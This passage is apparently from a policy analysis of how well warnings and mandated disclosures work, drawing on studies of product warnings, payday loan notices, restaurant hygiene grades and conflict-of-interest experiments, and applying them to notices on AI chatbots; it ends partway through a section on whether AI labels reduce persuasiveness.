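The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day. They knew exactly which apps to reject, and they lost almost nothing by rejecting one because the store offered ten apps a day. Even so, they obeyed the warnings substantially less often as the weeks went by. Some of the students saw warnings that kept changing, with new designs and animations. Their compliance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

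In experiments reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had become used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, even if they could consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this effect. An AI notice styled like a cookie banner may therefore get little attention even the first time people see it.

Cigarette warnings also lose some, but not all, of their effect over time. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review, includes a study of four countries in which this happened to both picture and text warnings, though Canada's lasted better than Britain's. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make a warning useless, but it is a problem for laws that require companion chatbots to repeat the same reminder every three hours, because by the second week a regular user may not take it in.

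### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most important difference between cigarettes and chatbots is that no cigarette is good for the smoker's health, while most of what a chatbot tells its users is sound. A smoker who responds to a warning by quitting for good is better off, so the warning doesn't need to help smokers choose between cigarettes. But a user who responds to an error warning by ignoring the chatbot altogether loses good advice along with the bad.

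The sensible response to an error warning is to check the answers, but this can take a long time. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, five of which are wrong, and each answer takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take more than eight hours, or 100 minutes for each mistake found. If most of the mistakes are as minor as a wrong release date for a film, the user is right not to bother. But skipping the check could be dangerous when the question is about a drug dose.

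A diner can use calorie labels to choose the salad over the pie because each dish has its own number. The usual warning under a chat box is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers to distrust.

Cigarette warnings also had the advantage of encouraging something many smokers already wanted to do. Smokers with pictures on their packs tried to quit more often without changing their minds about how dangerous smoking was. A user who receives slanted advice about savings accounts usually has no wish to resist it, because the advice seems good. The warning can help only by changing the user's judgement of that advice, and product warnings have affected judgement less than attention or understanding.

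AI companies could, in some respects, give better warnings than cigarette makers. A printed label is the same for every buyer, but software can show a warning only when it is relevant, vary its appearance and attach an easy instruction. A chatbot that has just given a dose of children's paracetamol could add "Check this against the leaflet in the box", which refers to a specific answer and gives an easy way to check it. That is much closer to the safe-use labels that change behaviour most.

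This only works if the software can identify risky answers. Questions about medicines are easy to recognise, but an answer that is wrong in an unexpected way may look like any other. Deliberately slanted advice raises a different problem, because the company that would have to disclose it often profits from it.

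## Does requiring companies to disclose information usually fail?

When a company profits from something its customers don't know, lawmakers often require the company to tell them. A mandated disclosure is a rule that requires one party to give another information before or during a transaction. For example, lenders must state what a loan costs, surgeons must explain the risks of an operation, and American police must tell suspects that they may stay silent.

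Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider want lawmakers to abandon mandated disclosure. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred disclosure rules in the statutes of three US states and concluded from a review of the evidence that mandated disclosure "chronically fails". They are right about many long and complicated disclosures. But their examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of disclosure rules fail. Some short, well-placed notices have changed what buyers or sellers do.

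### The argument against disclosure

The argument begins with why lawmakers favor disclosure. When a family loses its house or a patient dies, voters want lawmakers to act. Requiring disclosure costs the government almost nothing and appears to put the burden on the wrongdoer. It also does not restrict prices or products, so few people object. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act, the 1968 law that requires lenders to state the cost of credit in a standard form.

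A unanimous vote fits the professors' claim that legislators rarely ask whether a disclosure will work, though it doesn't make a law bad. When a disclosure fails, legislators tend to rewrite it. *TMI?* (2015), Bubb's review of the professors' later book, describes how Congress simplified the lending disclosures in 1980. Reformers were making the same complaints about them after the 2008 financial crisis.

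Disclosure can also fail because people don't read it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Another software site offered $1,000 in its licence terms, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that disclosing terms more prominently made almost no difference to how many shoppers read them.

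But companies write these terms mainly to protect themselves, and a critic on the website The Regulatory Review objects that the professors group them with disclosures that governments require. People ignoring a 2,000-word licence is also weak evidence that they would ignore a one-line notice they can see without clicking.

Police warnings are a better comparison, because the law requires them and they average only 96 words. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study that asked detainees to explain each part of the warning in their own words right after hearing it. Even with the easiest wording, only 38.5% showed good understanding. People also struggle with numbers. In another study they cite, 90% of consumers misunderstood how a loan's quoted interest rate relates to its annual percentage rate (APR), the standard measure of what credit costs.

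People who understand a disclosure may still not act on it. Between 78% and 96% of suspects waive their rights after the police warning. Some US states made doctors tell breast cancer patients about lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and leaves most of the breast. Use of the operation rose by only 6 to 13%, and the increase faded within a year. But some patients may have understood the disclosure and still preferred a mastectomy, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove a disclosure failed.

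Even a good notice competes with all the others for people's attention. One document can contain too much information, which the professors call overload, or a person can receive too many documents, which they call accumulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the professors' book of the same name, gives the example of a mortgage form that a US regulator redesigned. The new form did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms when they sign for the loan. He compares people's attention to a common pasture that each new rule depletes a little more, with no lawmaker looking after the whole. The experiments in which ordinary notifications dulled people's attention to security warnings give his argument some support.

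The professors argue that shortening a form can't make a complicated decision simple. The APR, for example, helps borrowers compare two 30-year fixed-rate loans, but it doesn't help them decide whether a cheaper loan is worth taking if it has a penalty for early repayment. This objection is good when people need many facts, but weaker when one fact would settle the matter, such as that a restaurant's kitchen is filthy.

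The professors also think disclosure keeps lawmakers from passing better rules, because they can require a notice and say they have dealt with the problem. This is hard to test, since nobody can observe the law that a legislature would have passed instead. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) thinks the professors overstate their case but agrees that disclosure gives lawmakers an excuse to avoid harder choices.

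Disclosure can also do harm. According to a study the professors cite, hospitals and surgeons became more reluctant to treat the sickest patients after report cards on heart surgery appeared. This is a point against report cards, but it also counts against the view that disclosure does nothing, because the report cards clearly changed how providers behaved.

### Disclosures that change sellers

Craswell agrees with "roughly 85%" of what the professors say, but he objects that they never define success and points out that disclosures can have quite different aims. A static disclosure helps people choose better from what is already on sale, as when a hygiene grade leads a diner to choose a clean restaurant over a dirty one. A dynamic disclosure gives sellers a reason to improve what they sell. If the dirty restaurant cleans its kitchen to get a better grade, every customer benefits, including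 those who never look at the grade. A survey of how many diners read and understood the grades would not measure this benefit.

Dynamic disclosure usually needs some attentive buyers, but not many. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and makes $20 from each. By adding a harsh term to its contract, it can make another $1 from each customer who stays. If 20 customers (two in every 1,000) read the contract and leave, the company loses $400 and gains $9,980, so it adds the term. If 500 customers (5%) leave, it loses $10,000 and gains $9,500, so it doesn't. In this example, a careful 5% would protect everyone else. Economists call this the "informed minority" argument. Bakos and colleagues tested it and found that the share of shoppers who open a software licence is far below 5%.

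Disclosure sometimes leads sellers to improve even when buyers don't switch. The economist Ginger Jin gives examples in The Regulatory Review. After Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the centres with bad ratings, although the ratings had no effect on patient numbers overall. When water companies had to tell customers about contaminants, large ones reduced their violations by 30 to 44%, even though customers could hardly switch to another supplier. Jin thinks the fear of looking bad in public may be enough to make companies improve.

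Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a dynamic success, but the example has turned out to be much weaker than it looked. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display their hygiene grades, given as letters. Jin and her colleague Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, diners had begun to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the local debates it identified.

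Ho and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles figures, going back to 1983, whereas the original study covered only 1995 to 1999. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, they found the same apparent effect, even though grading policy there hadn't changed.

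In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that illness in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California, though not clearly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the evidence of an effect disappears when just two earlier years of data are added, and that northern California was not a fair comparison.

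The critics are more convincing, since the outbreak explains the fall even if the grades had no effect. But they didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' choices. Los Angeles restaurants may well have become cleaner, although the Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, which could explain some of the rise in scores.

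A later test put San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only for the minority of restaurants with poor hygiene, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get a second one.

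### A notice that changed borrowers

A well-designed disclosure can also help buyers directly. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, with a fee of about $15 for every $100 borrowed. Many people renew them repeatedly, and the fees add up. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* describes an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse with 1,441 borrowers at 77 stores. Staff normally handed over the cash in a plain envelope. For some borrowers, the researchers printed a comparison in dollars on the envelope, showing that borrowing $300 for three months costs $270 in payday fees but only $15 in interest on a credit card.

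In later pay cycles, these borrowers were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow than those with the ordinary envelope, a relative drop of 11% that implies a fall from about 54% to 48%. They also borrowed $55 less per pay cycle, a drop of 23%. A second envelope, which showed the APR alongside mortgage and credit card rates, reduced borrowing by $38 per cycle, but its effect on whether people borrowed at all was less reliable. The stores already had to display their fees and disclose the APR, so the dollar envelope seems to have worked by adding up the fees for borrowers.

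Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that the experiment had a serious limit because the lender's behaviour stayed the same throughout. Lenders required by law to disclose might raise their prices or obscure the message. Texas provided a test of this in 2012, when it began requiring a notice that combined the dollar comparison with APRs and typical repayment patterns. Wang and Burke (2022), in *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas*, found that loan volume fell by 12% over the first six months and prices didn't rise to compensate.

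Austin and Dallas went further, capping each loan at 20% of the borrower's gross monthly income and making borrowers repay a quarter of the original loan with each renewal. Loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas, but only once the cities began to enforce the rules, several months after they took effect. The limits reduced borrowing far more than the notice did, though they also blocked loans for people who might have had good reasons to borrow. Local officials had passed the limits because they thought the state's law was too lenient, so in this case disclosure didn't prevent stronger rules.

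Bubb thinks the professors' criticism applies to disclosures that supply facts for careful deliberation, which people mostly avoid, but not to those that push people in one direction by appealing to quick, intuitive judgement, as the pictures on cigarette packs do. Pushing people in one direction suits products that most people should use less, but not chatbots that mostly give good advice.

### Fine print, autonomy and the professors' answer

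Repealing mandated disclosures wouldn't eliminate fine print. In an essay whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar’s & Schneider’s Book on Disclosure*, the law professor Margaret Jane Radin points out that many of the rules exist because of what companies write when they are free to choose. Companies exploit customers' failure to read or understand their terms, and customers still wouldn't read them if the rules were repealed. This is a good argument against repealing disclosure rules without replacing them. It doesn't show that disclosure protects anyone, since a law could instead restrict what the terms may say.

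Other people defend disclosure as a form of respect for adults' right to make their own decisions. On this view, a patient who hears the risks of an operation and ignores them has still received what the surgeon owed her. The European argument for a "right to know" about AI content is similar. Craswell lists autonomy and better decisions as separate aims, and sets autonomy aside partly because scholars haven't worked out what it implies for disclosure policy.

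Ben-Shahar and Schneider object that many people don't want to make the decisions that disclosure is meant to inform. In one study that Bubb cites from their book, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose a treatment for them. The other half have a fair claim to be told, but giving them a form that nobody can follow doesn't meet that claim.

The professors replied to several of their critics in The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*. They say they do not oppose fraud laws, product ratings or reports that companies send to regulators. They object only to rules that require one party to a transaction to give the other information so that the other can decide well. They acknowledge "few modest successes" but think the failures greatly outweigh them. They also doubt that food labels help less literate shoppers much, though these shoppers need help most. Ideally, they would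 repeal every useless disclosure requirement, partly because each disclosure takes attention away from the rest.

Their narrower claim still covers the payday notice, which changed behaviour under a real law. Craswell also notes that they leave out voluntary disclosures and some successes, and that an earlier book of 18 case studies by other researchers found mixed results. Bubb proposes that researchers test each disclosure and lawmakers keep the ones that work, which seems more sensible than a presumption against disclosure.

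### What AI notices have in common with the successes

Like the more effective product warnings, the notices that influenced buyers were short and appeared close to when people made their choice. They gave a specific fact, such as $270 in fees or a poor hygiene score, and buyers had an easy alternative, such as another restaurant or a smaller loan. Where sellers improved, the disclosed fact usually varied between sellers, so a seller that improved could compare better with its competitors.

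Most AI notices are short, and many appear on the same screen as the advice. But a notice like "This chatbot is AI, and may make mistakes" is true of every chatbot on the market. A company that halves its error rate can show the same sentence as a careless rival, so the notice gives it no reason to improve. Some types of notice give companies much more reason to improve than others.

| Type of notice | Does it differ between companies or products? | How could a company avoid or improve it? |
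|---|---|---|
| AI-identity disclosure | Hardly, since every chatbot needs the same one | Only by using a human instead |
| Error warning | No, if the wording is general | It couldn't, unless the notice gave a measured error rate |
| Bias warning | Only if it names a particular bias or gives its size | By reducing the bias |
| AI-content label | Yes, between one item and another | By using less AI, or by hiding its use |
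| Sponsorship disclosure | Yes | By refusing commissions |
| Intent disclosure | Yes | By dropping the instruction to persuade |

Sponsorship and intent disclosures therefore have the best chance of changing how companies behave. A bank might give up its commission on savings account B rather than mention it in every conversation, and a company might drop an instruction that it would be embarrassed to publish. Either could happen even if few users read the disclosure, but someone would have to notice it, perhaps a journalist or a competitor.

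Companies could also respond badly, like the surgeons who avoided the sickest patients. A publisher might hide its use of AI to escape a label, or a shop might replace commissions with a form of payment the law doesn't mention. And if the notice becomes as common as the cookie banner, the embarrassment may wear off.

Most current AI disclosure laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which gives companies almost no reason to make their chatbots more accurate or less biased. Labels on AI-generated content encourage companies to use less AI rather than better AI.

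## What happens when an adviser admits a conflict of interest?

Sponsorship disclosures are among the more promising kinds of AI notice, but much of what researchers know about them comes from studies of human advisers. An adviser has a conflict of interest when their own gain is at odds with their duty to the client, as when a financial adviser earns a bonus for selling a particular fund. Regulators often require advisers to disclose the conflict so that clients can treat the advice with more skepticism.

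Requiring advisers to disclose a conflict of interest can change their advice, contrary to the assumption behind this remedy. In several experiments, advisers who had to disclose a conflict exaggerated more, and their clients earned less than when advisers did not disclose it. In other experiments, disclosure protected clients, most clearly when it led advisers to decline the conflict.

### The jars of coins

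Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, each to play either an adviser or an estimator for six rounds. In each round, an adviser examined a jar closely, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

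Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. Some advisers shared the estimator's interest because they also earned more for an accurate guess. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In half of the conflicted groups, estimators weren't told about this. In the rest, they saw a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, explaining that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed.

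| Average per jar | Same interest | Secret conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Suggestion minus guess | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
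| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

An undisclosed conflict of interest raised advisers' average suggested value for the jar by $3.68, and disclosing the conflict raised it by another $4.00. Advisers who disclosed the conflict suggested about $7 more than they privately thought the jar was worth.

The note made estimators warier. They guessed $3.35 below the average suggestion when they didn't know about the conflict and $6.02 below it when they did. The extra $2.67 offset only two-thirds of the $4.00 increase in advisers' suggestions, so the estimators' guesses still rose by $1.33.

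A discount of $6.02 would have been about right if advisers hadn't changed their advice. Subtracting it from the $20.16 that advisers suggested when their conflict was secret gives $14.14, almost exactly what estimators guessed when their advisers had no conflict. The estimators took the warning seriously, but they didn't allow for it making advisers exaggerate more.

When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, estimators earned 34 cents (21%) less per round and advisers earned 36 cents (24%) more. Neither change was quite statistically significant, but the increase in estimators' errors was.

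The experiment is harder to interpret because nearly everyone undervalued the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so the inflated advice sometimes pushed people towards the truth. The average guess under disclosure was only two cents off, but individual guesses were still far out, some much too high and others much too low. When the researchers recalculated everyone's earnings as if each jar held what the unconflicted advisers thought it held, the estimators' loss and the advisers' gain both became significant.

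### House prices

Cain and colleagues then ran an experiment without this problem, in which participants estimated the prices of four houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. The 261 participants knew more about houses than about jars of coins, and their private estimates were closer to the truth. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers had information that estimators lacked, including recent sale prices of similar homes. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out the notice by hand, which made it hard to overlook.

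Cain reports that conflicted advisers suggested house prices averaging about $236,000 when they did not disclose their conflict and $255,000 when they did. After disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by about $11,000 more, which offset only part of the $19,000 increase. Their guesses were therefore $8,000 higher, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Their earnings fell by more than a third, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, which was a statistically significant drop.

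Before judging each of the last two houses, estimators learned the true price of the previous one, but this feedback didn't noticeably help them. Most real house buyers probably get even less feedback, since they are unlikely to learn the final prices of houses they considered but didn't buy. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a later paper with four studies, again concluded that disclosure backfires when people discount the advice too little.

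### Why people discount too little

A number can influence people's judgement even when they know they should ignore it, an effect called anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, with accurate answers improving their chances of winning $100. Before answering, they saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Students who saw high figures still gave higher answers than those who saw low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference.

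Even someone who resists the anchor has to work out how biased the adviser is. That depends on how honest the adviser is and how much the money tempts them, and clients can observe neither. Many people also think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption. If their own doctor seems decent, they may conclude that there is no bias to correct for, although a decent doctor can favour a sponsor's drug without realising it.

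Disclosure can make an adviser more persuasive. A patient whose doctor discloses research funding from a drug's maker may take this as a sign that the doctor is honest or knows the drug well.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse advice. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect clients to discount what they say and raise their suggestions to compensate. An adviser who wants a client to guess $20, and expects the client to subtract $4 from any suggestion, will suggest $24.

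The other explanation is moral licensing, in which disclosure makes advisers feel less guilty about giving biased advice because they have warned the client. An adviser who would hesitate to mislead a trusting client may think it acceptable to mislead one who has been warned.

Moral licensing and strategic behavior could both lead advisers to make higher suggestions, so the coin-jar results can't distinguish between them. Other evidence supports moral licensing. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) reports that the 2011 paper found advisers considered biased advice less immoral when the conflict of interest was disclosed. Advisers who were only being strategic would have no obvious reason to change their moral views.

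### The pressure to comply

Clients may follow advice they don't trust because refusing would be awkward. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on this, in which people chose between two lotteries. Each lottery was a die roll for small prizes such as gift vouchers and chocolate bars. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in an early test preferred it.

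In the first experiment, an adviser recommended one of the lotteries to a stranger, who could see all the prizes and chose in front of the adviser. When advisers had no conflict, 93% of choosers took lottery A. Advisers with a conflict got a roll of their own only if the chooser took lottery B, and most of them recommended B. Some had to disclose this conflict to the chooser in writing, including the words "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

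Disclosure raised the share of choosers who took the worse lottery from 42% to 76%. Choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. The researchers compare this pressure to meeting a beggar. People may give money once they meet one, even if they would have crossed the street to avoid the meeting.

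The later experiments varied the prizes, the source of the disclosure and whether the choice was private. The table gives the share of choosers who took the worse lottery.

| Experiment | Adviser kept quiet | Adviser disclosed | Third party disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 42% | 76% | Not tested |
| 2. Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | Not tested |
| 3. Different source | Not tested | 75% | 53% |
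| 4. Different source, and whether the adviser knew of the disclosure | Not tested | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew, 43% if not |
| 5a. Choice in private | 12% | 42% | Not tested |
| 5b. Choice in front of the adviser, then a private chance to change it | 21%, then 21% | 71%, then 41% | Not tested |
| 6. One prize that only the adviser knew | 55% | 82% | Not tested |

Choosers found it easier to refuse the advice when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict, and easier still when the adviser didn't know they had been told. Refusing then no longer looked like a personal refusal to help. Choosers also found it easier to refuse when they could decide in private or had a chance to reconsider. These results count against the idea that choosers were simply being generous, since taking lottery B helped the adviser just as much when the choice was private.

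But none of these changes made disclosing a conflict better than not disclosing it. Even when people chose in private, 42% took the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. The researchers never compared third-party disclosure with no disclosure in the same experiment, so it may protect people or only do less harm than disclosure by the adviser.

People may also be more willing to give up a voucher than their savings. In the second experiment, the top prize was a $50 voucher instead of a $20 one, and disclosure had an even larger effect, but both sums are much smaller than a pension. But a client may find it harder to refuse an adviser they have known for years than a stranger. Whether people feel as awkward about refusing a chatbot's advice is a separate question.

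The first experiment also produced some evidence of moral licensing. Advisers whose chooser took lottery B could then pick either lottery for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took lottery A, compared with 33% of those who had not. They chose in private, so their choice couldn't influence anyone. The advisers who hadn't disclosed may have wanted to convince themselves that B was a good recommendation, while those who had may have felt no need to. With larger prizes, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

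### When borrowers distrust the wrong loan

Clients can also react too strongly. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. Lenders often paid brokers a premium for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate, typically about $2,500 on a $100,000 loan at three-quarters of a percentage point above the lender's standard rate. A broker could use this money to reduce the borrower's upfront fees or keep it, and the department worried that many were keeping it.

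Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the notice for the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. They showed over 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two imaginary loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, without saying which loan was whose. Some customers also saw one of three versions of the notice, which appeared only on the broker's loan. The proposal exempted direct lenders, although they too earn more from loans at higher rates.

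| Share of customers | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the broker's loan as cheaper when it was | About 90% | 63–72% |
| Chose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Said either loan would do when both cost the same | 78–83% | 25–30% |

When the two loans cost the same, most customers who saw the notice and picked one of them picked the direct lender's.

The notice distracted borrowers from what they would pay. On the proposed form, a broker might list a charge of $4,000 and subtract a lender payment of $2,500, leaving the borrower to pay $1,500. As Lacko and Pappalardo explain, a direct lender offering the same loan would list only $1,500. Both loans cost the borrower the same, but only the broker's form shows the $4,000. Unlike the estimators in the jar study, these borrowers could see the prices, so they didn't need to discount any advice.

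The experiment probably exaggerates how many borrowers would make this mistake in practice. The researchers shortened the forms, which made people more likely to read the notice. They also never tested a case where the broker's loan cost more than the lender's, in which distrust of brokers would have led people to the right answer. But about 90% of customers could already identify the cheaper loan without the notice, so the notice could have helped only a few.

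Lacko and Pappalardo recommend clear disclosure of loan costs instead. The dollar comparison on the payday loan envelopes did reduce borrowing, and it showed what the borrower would pay rather than what the lender would earn.

### Advisers who refuse the conflict

Advisers in the experiments with jars, houses and lotteries could not avoid the conflict, but many real advisers can. A doctor, for example, can decline a drug company's gifts and so have nothing to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether having to disclose conflicts makes advisers more likely to avoid them.

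Their advisers knew exactly how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while clients saw only a small corner of it. Clients earned $5 if they guessed the total to within ten dots, and advisers earned more if clients guessed too high. In the first experiment advisers couldn't avoid this conflict, and disclosure backfired again. Advisers who disclosed the conflict overstated the total by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who didn't.

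In the second experiment, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the client was accurate and earning $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. When they could keep their choice secret, 63% chose the conflicted pay, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%, and their average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. In a third experiment, disclosure reduced the share of advisers who chose the conflicted pay from 39% to 16%.

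Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons. In the second experiment, they earned an average of $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted, so they weren't just protecting their income. Advisers who chose the conflict showed no clear sign of moral licensing, perhaps because it is harder to feel blameless about a conflict one could have avoided. However, only 17 advisers accepted the conflict knowing they would have to disclose it.

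Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. All 65 advisers who had turned down the conflict of interest chose to say so, and only 24% of advisers accepted it. But the researchers told clients when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, whereas in everyday life people often fail to notice that an adviser has said nothing about their pay.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Research that Deck and Tracy cite found that a US federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public barely changed the average payment, and that companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states with similar laws, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Disclosure may therefore persuade doctors to give up small payments without deterring them from accepting larger ones.

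### Reputation, punishment and professional norms

Disclosure has also improved advice in some experiments where advisers still had a conflict of interest. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three examples. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and clients learned how earlier advice had turned out. Church and Kuang found that it reduced bias when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found the same under a professional norm of putting clients first, as in medicine.

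Cain, who helped run the coin-jar experiment, and Banker argue that these studies made dishonesty unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and many advisers gave figures outside it. Clients received feedback showing that the adviser had lied, and a disclosed conflict made the lie look even worse. In Church and Kuang's study, a client only had to choose sanctions, and the system automatically punished the adviser if they had lied. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew they were recommending a clearly worse option for the patient.

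Real advice is usually harder to judge. A doctor who prescribes too many opioids may believe the patient needs them, and a good investment can lose money through bad luck. Clients can rarely prove that an adviser was biased, and the adviser may not realise it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the results apply to most medical or financial advice. But obvious dishonesty isn't enough to make disclosure work. In the lottery and dot experiments, advisers also knew which option or number was right, and disclosure backfired when they couldn't avoid the conflict. Those advisers faced no punishment or loss of reputation. Disclosure seems to work only when clients can recognise bad advice and advisers lose something by giving it.

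Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers competed for clients who couldn't easily judge the advice. Half of the 72 participants were advisers and half were clients. Clients chose between two advisers using star ratings from earlier clients, then used the chosen adviser's estimates to choose between two jars of coins, A and B. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client and another 50 cents if the client took jar A. Clients later learned the exact value of the jar they had taken, but only the approximate value of the other one.

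An extra star in an adviser's rating made clients about 32 percentage points more likely to pick that adviser. Advisers showed no significant bias towards jar A when clients didn't know about the bonus, but when clients did know, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients who knew about the bonus were also about 10 percentage points more likely to take jar A after seeing the same estimates, perhaps because they wanted to help the adviser.

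The bias was only about 3% of a typical estimate, and in the most cautious analysis it wasn't statistically significant at the usual level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that disclosure does harm in a competitive market, but better evidence that reputation can keep advisers honest without disclosure, at least when they earn more for winning a client (75 cents) than from the bonus (50 cents).

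### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is most likely to backfire when advisers can't avoid the conflict, clients can't check the advice, and advisers lose nothing by exaggerating. Disclosing face to face also puts pressure on clients to follow the advice. Clients who often deal with the same kind of adviser, such as professional investors, may know how much to discount the advice, but most people don't choose a mortgage or a surgeon often enough to learn.

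Suppose a bank pays its branch staff a commission on savings account B and requires them to tell customers about the commission in person. A customer may not know how much to discount the advice, and may take B anyway to avoid an awkward moment. The bank could reduce the awkwardness by sending the notice separately and letting customers decide at home. It could also put independent advice next to its own, so that customers don't have to guess the size of the bias. Showing people biased and unbiased advice together was the only remedy for inadequate discounting that Cain and colleagues identified in their 2011 paper.

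Customers would be safer still if staff could choose a fixed salary instead of commission and tell customers so. Having to disclose a commission would then give staff a reason to refuse it, and customers wouldn't have to correct for its influence on the advice. If the bank insists on commission, the disclosure requirement would have to give the bank a reason to drop it.

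## Does knowing that a source is AI make it less persuasive?

Most AI laws require a chatbot to disclose only that it is an AI, not that it has a conflict of interest. That disclosure alone could make its advice less persuasive if people trust machines less than they trust other people.

In studies, labeling a well-argued message as AI-generated has usually made little or no difference to how persuasive it is. Labels have mattered more when people would otherwise have taken the AI for a person, especially when they had to interact with it rather than weigh its arguments.

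### Policy messages with and without a label

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans. Each person rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and then rated their support again. The four policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading them.

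An AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told one group that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and another that a human policy expert had written it. They told a third group nothing about the author. All three groups read the same text about a given policy, so only the label differed.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The table shows how much the AI label changed that.

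| Comparison | Difference in persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label, without people who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
| AI label against human label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

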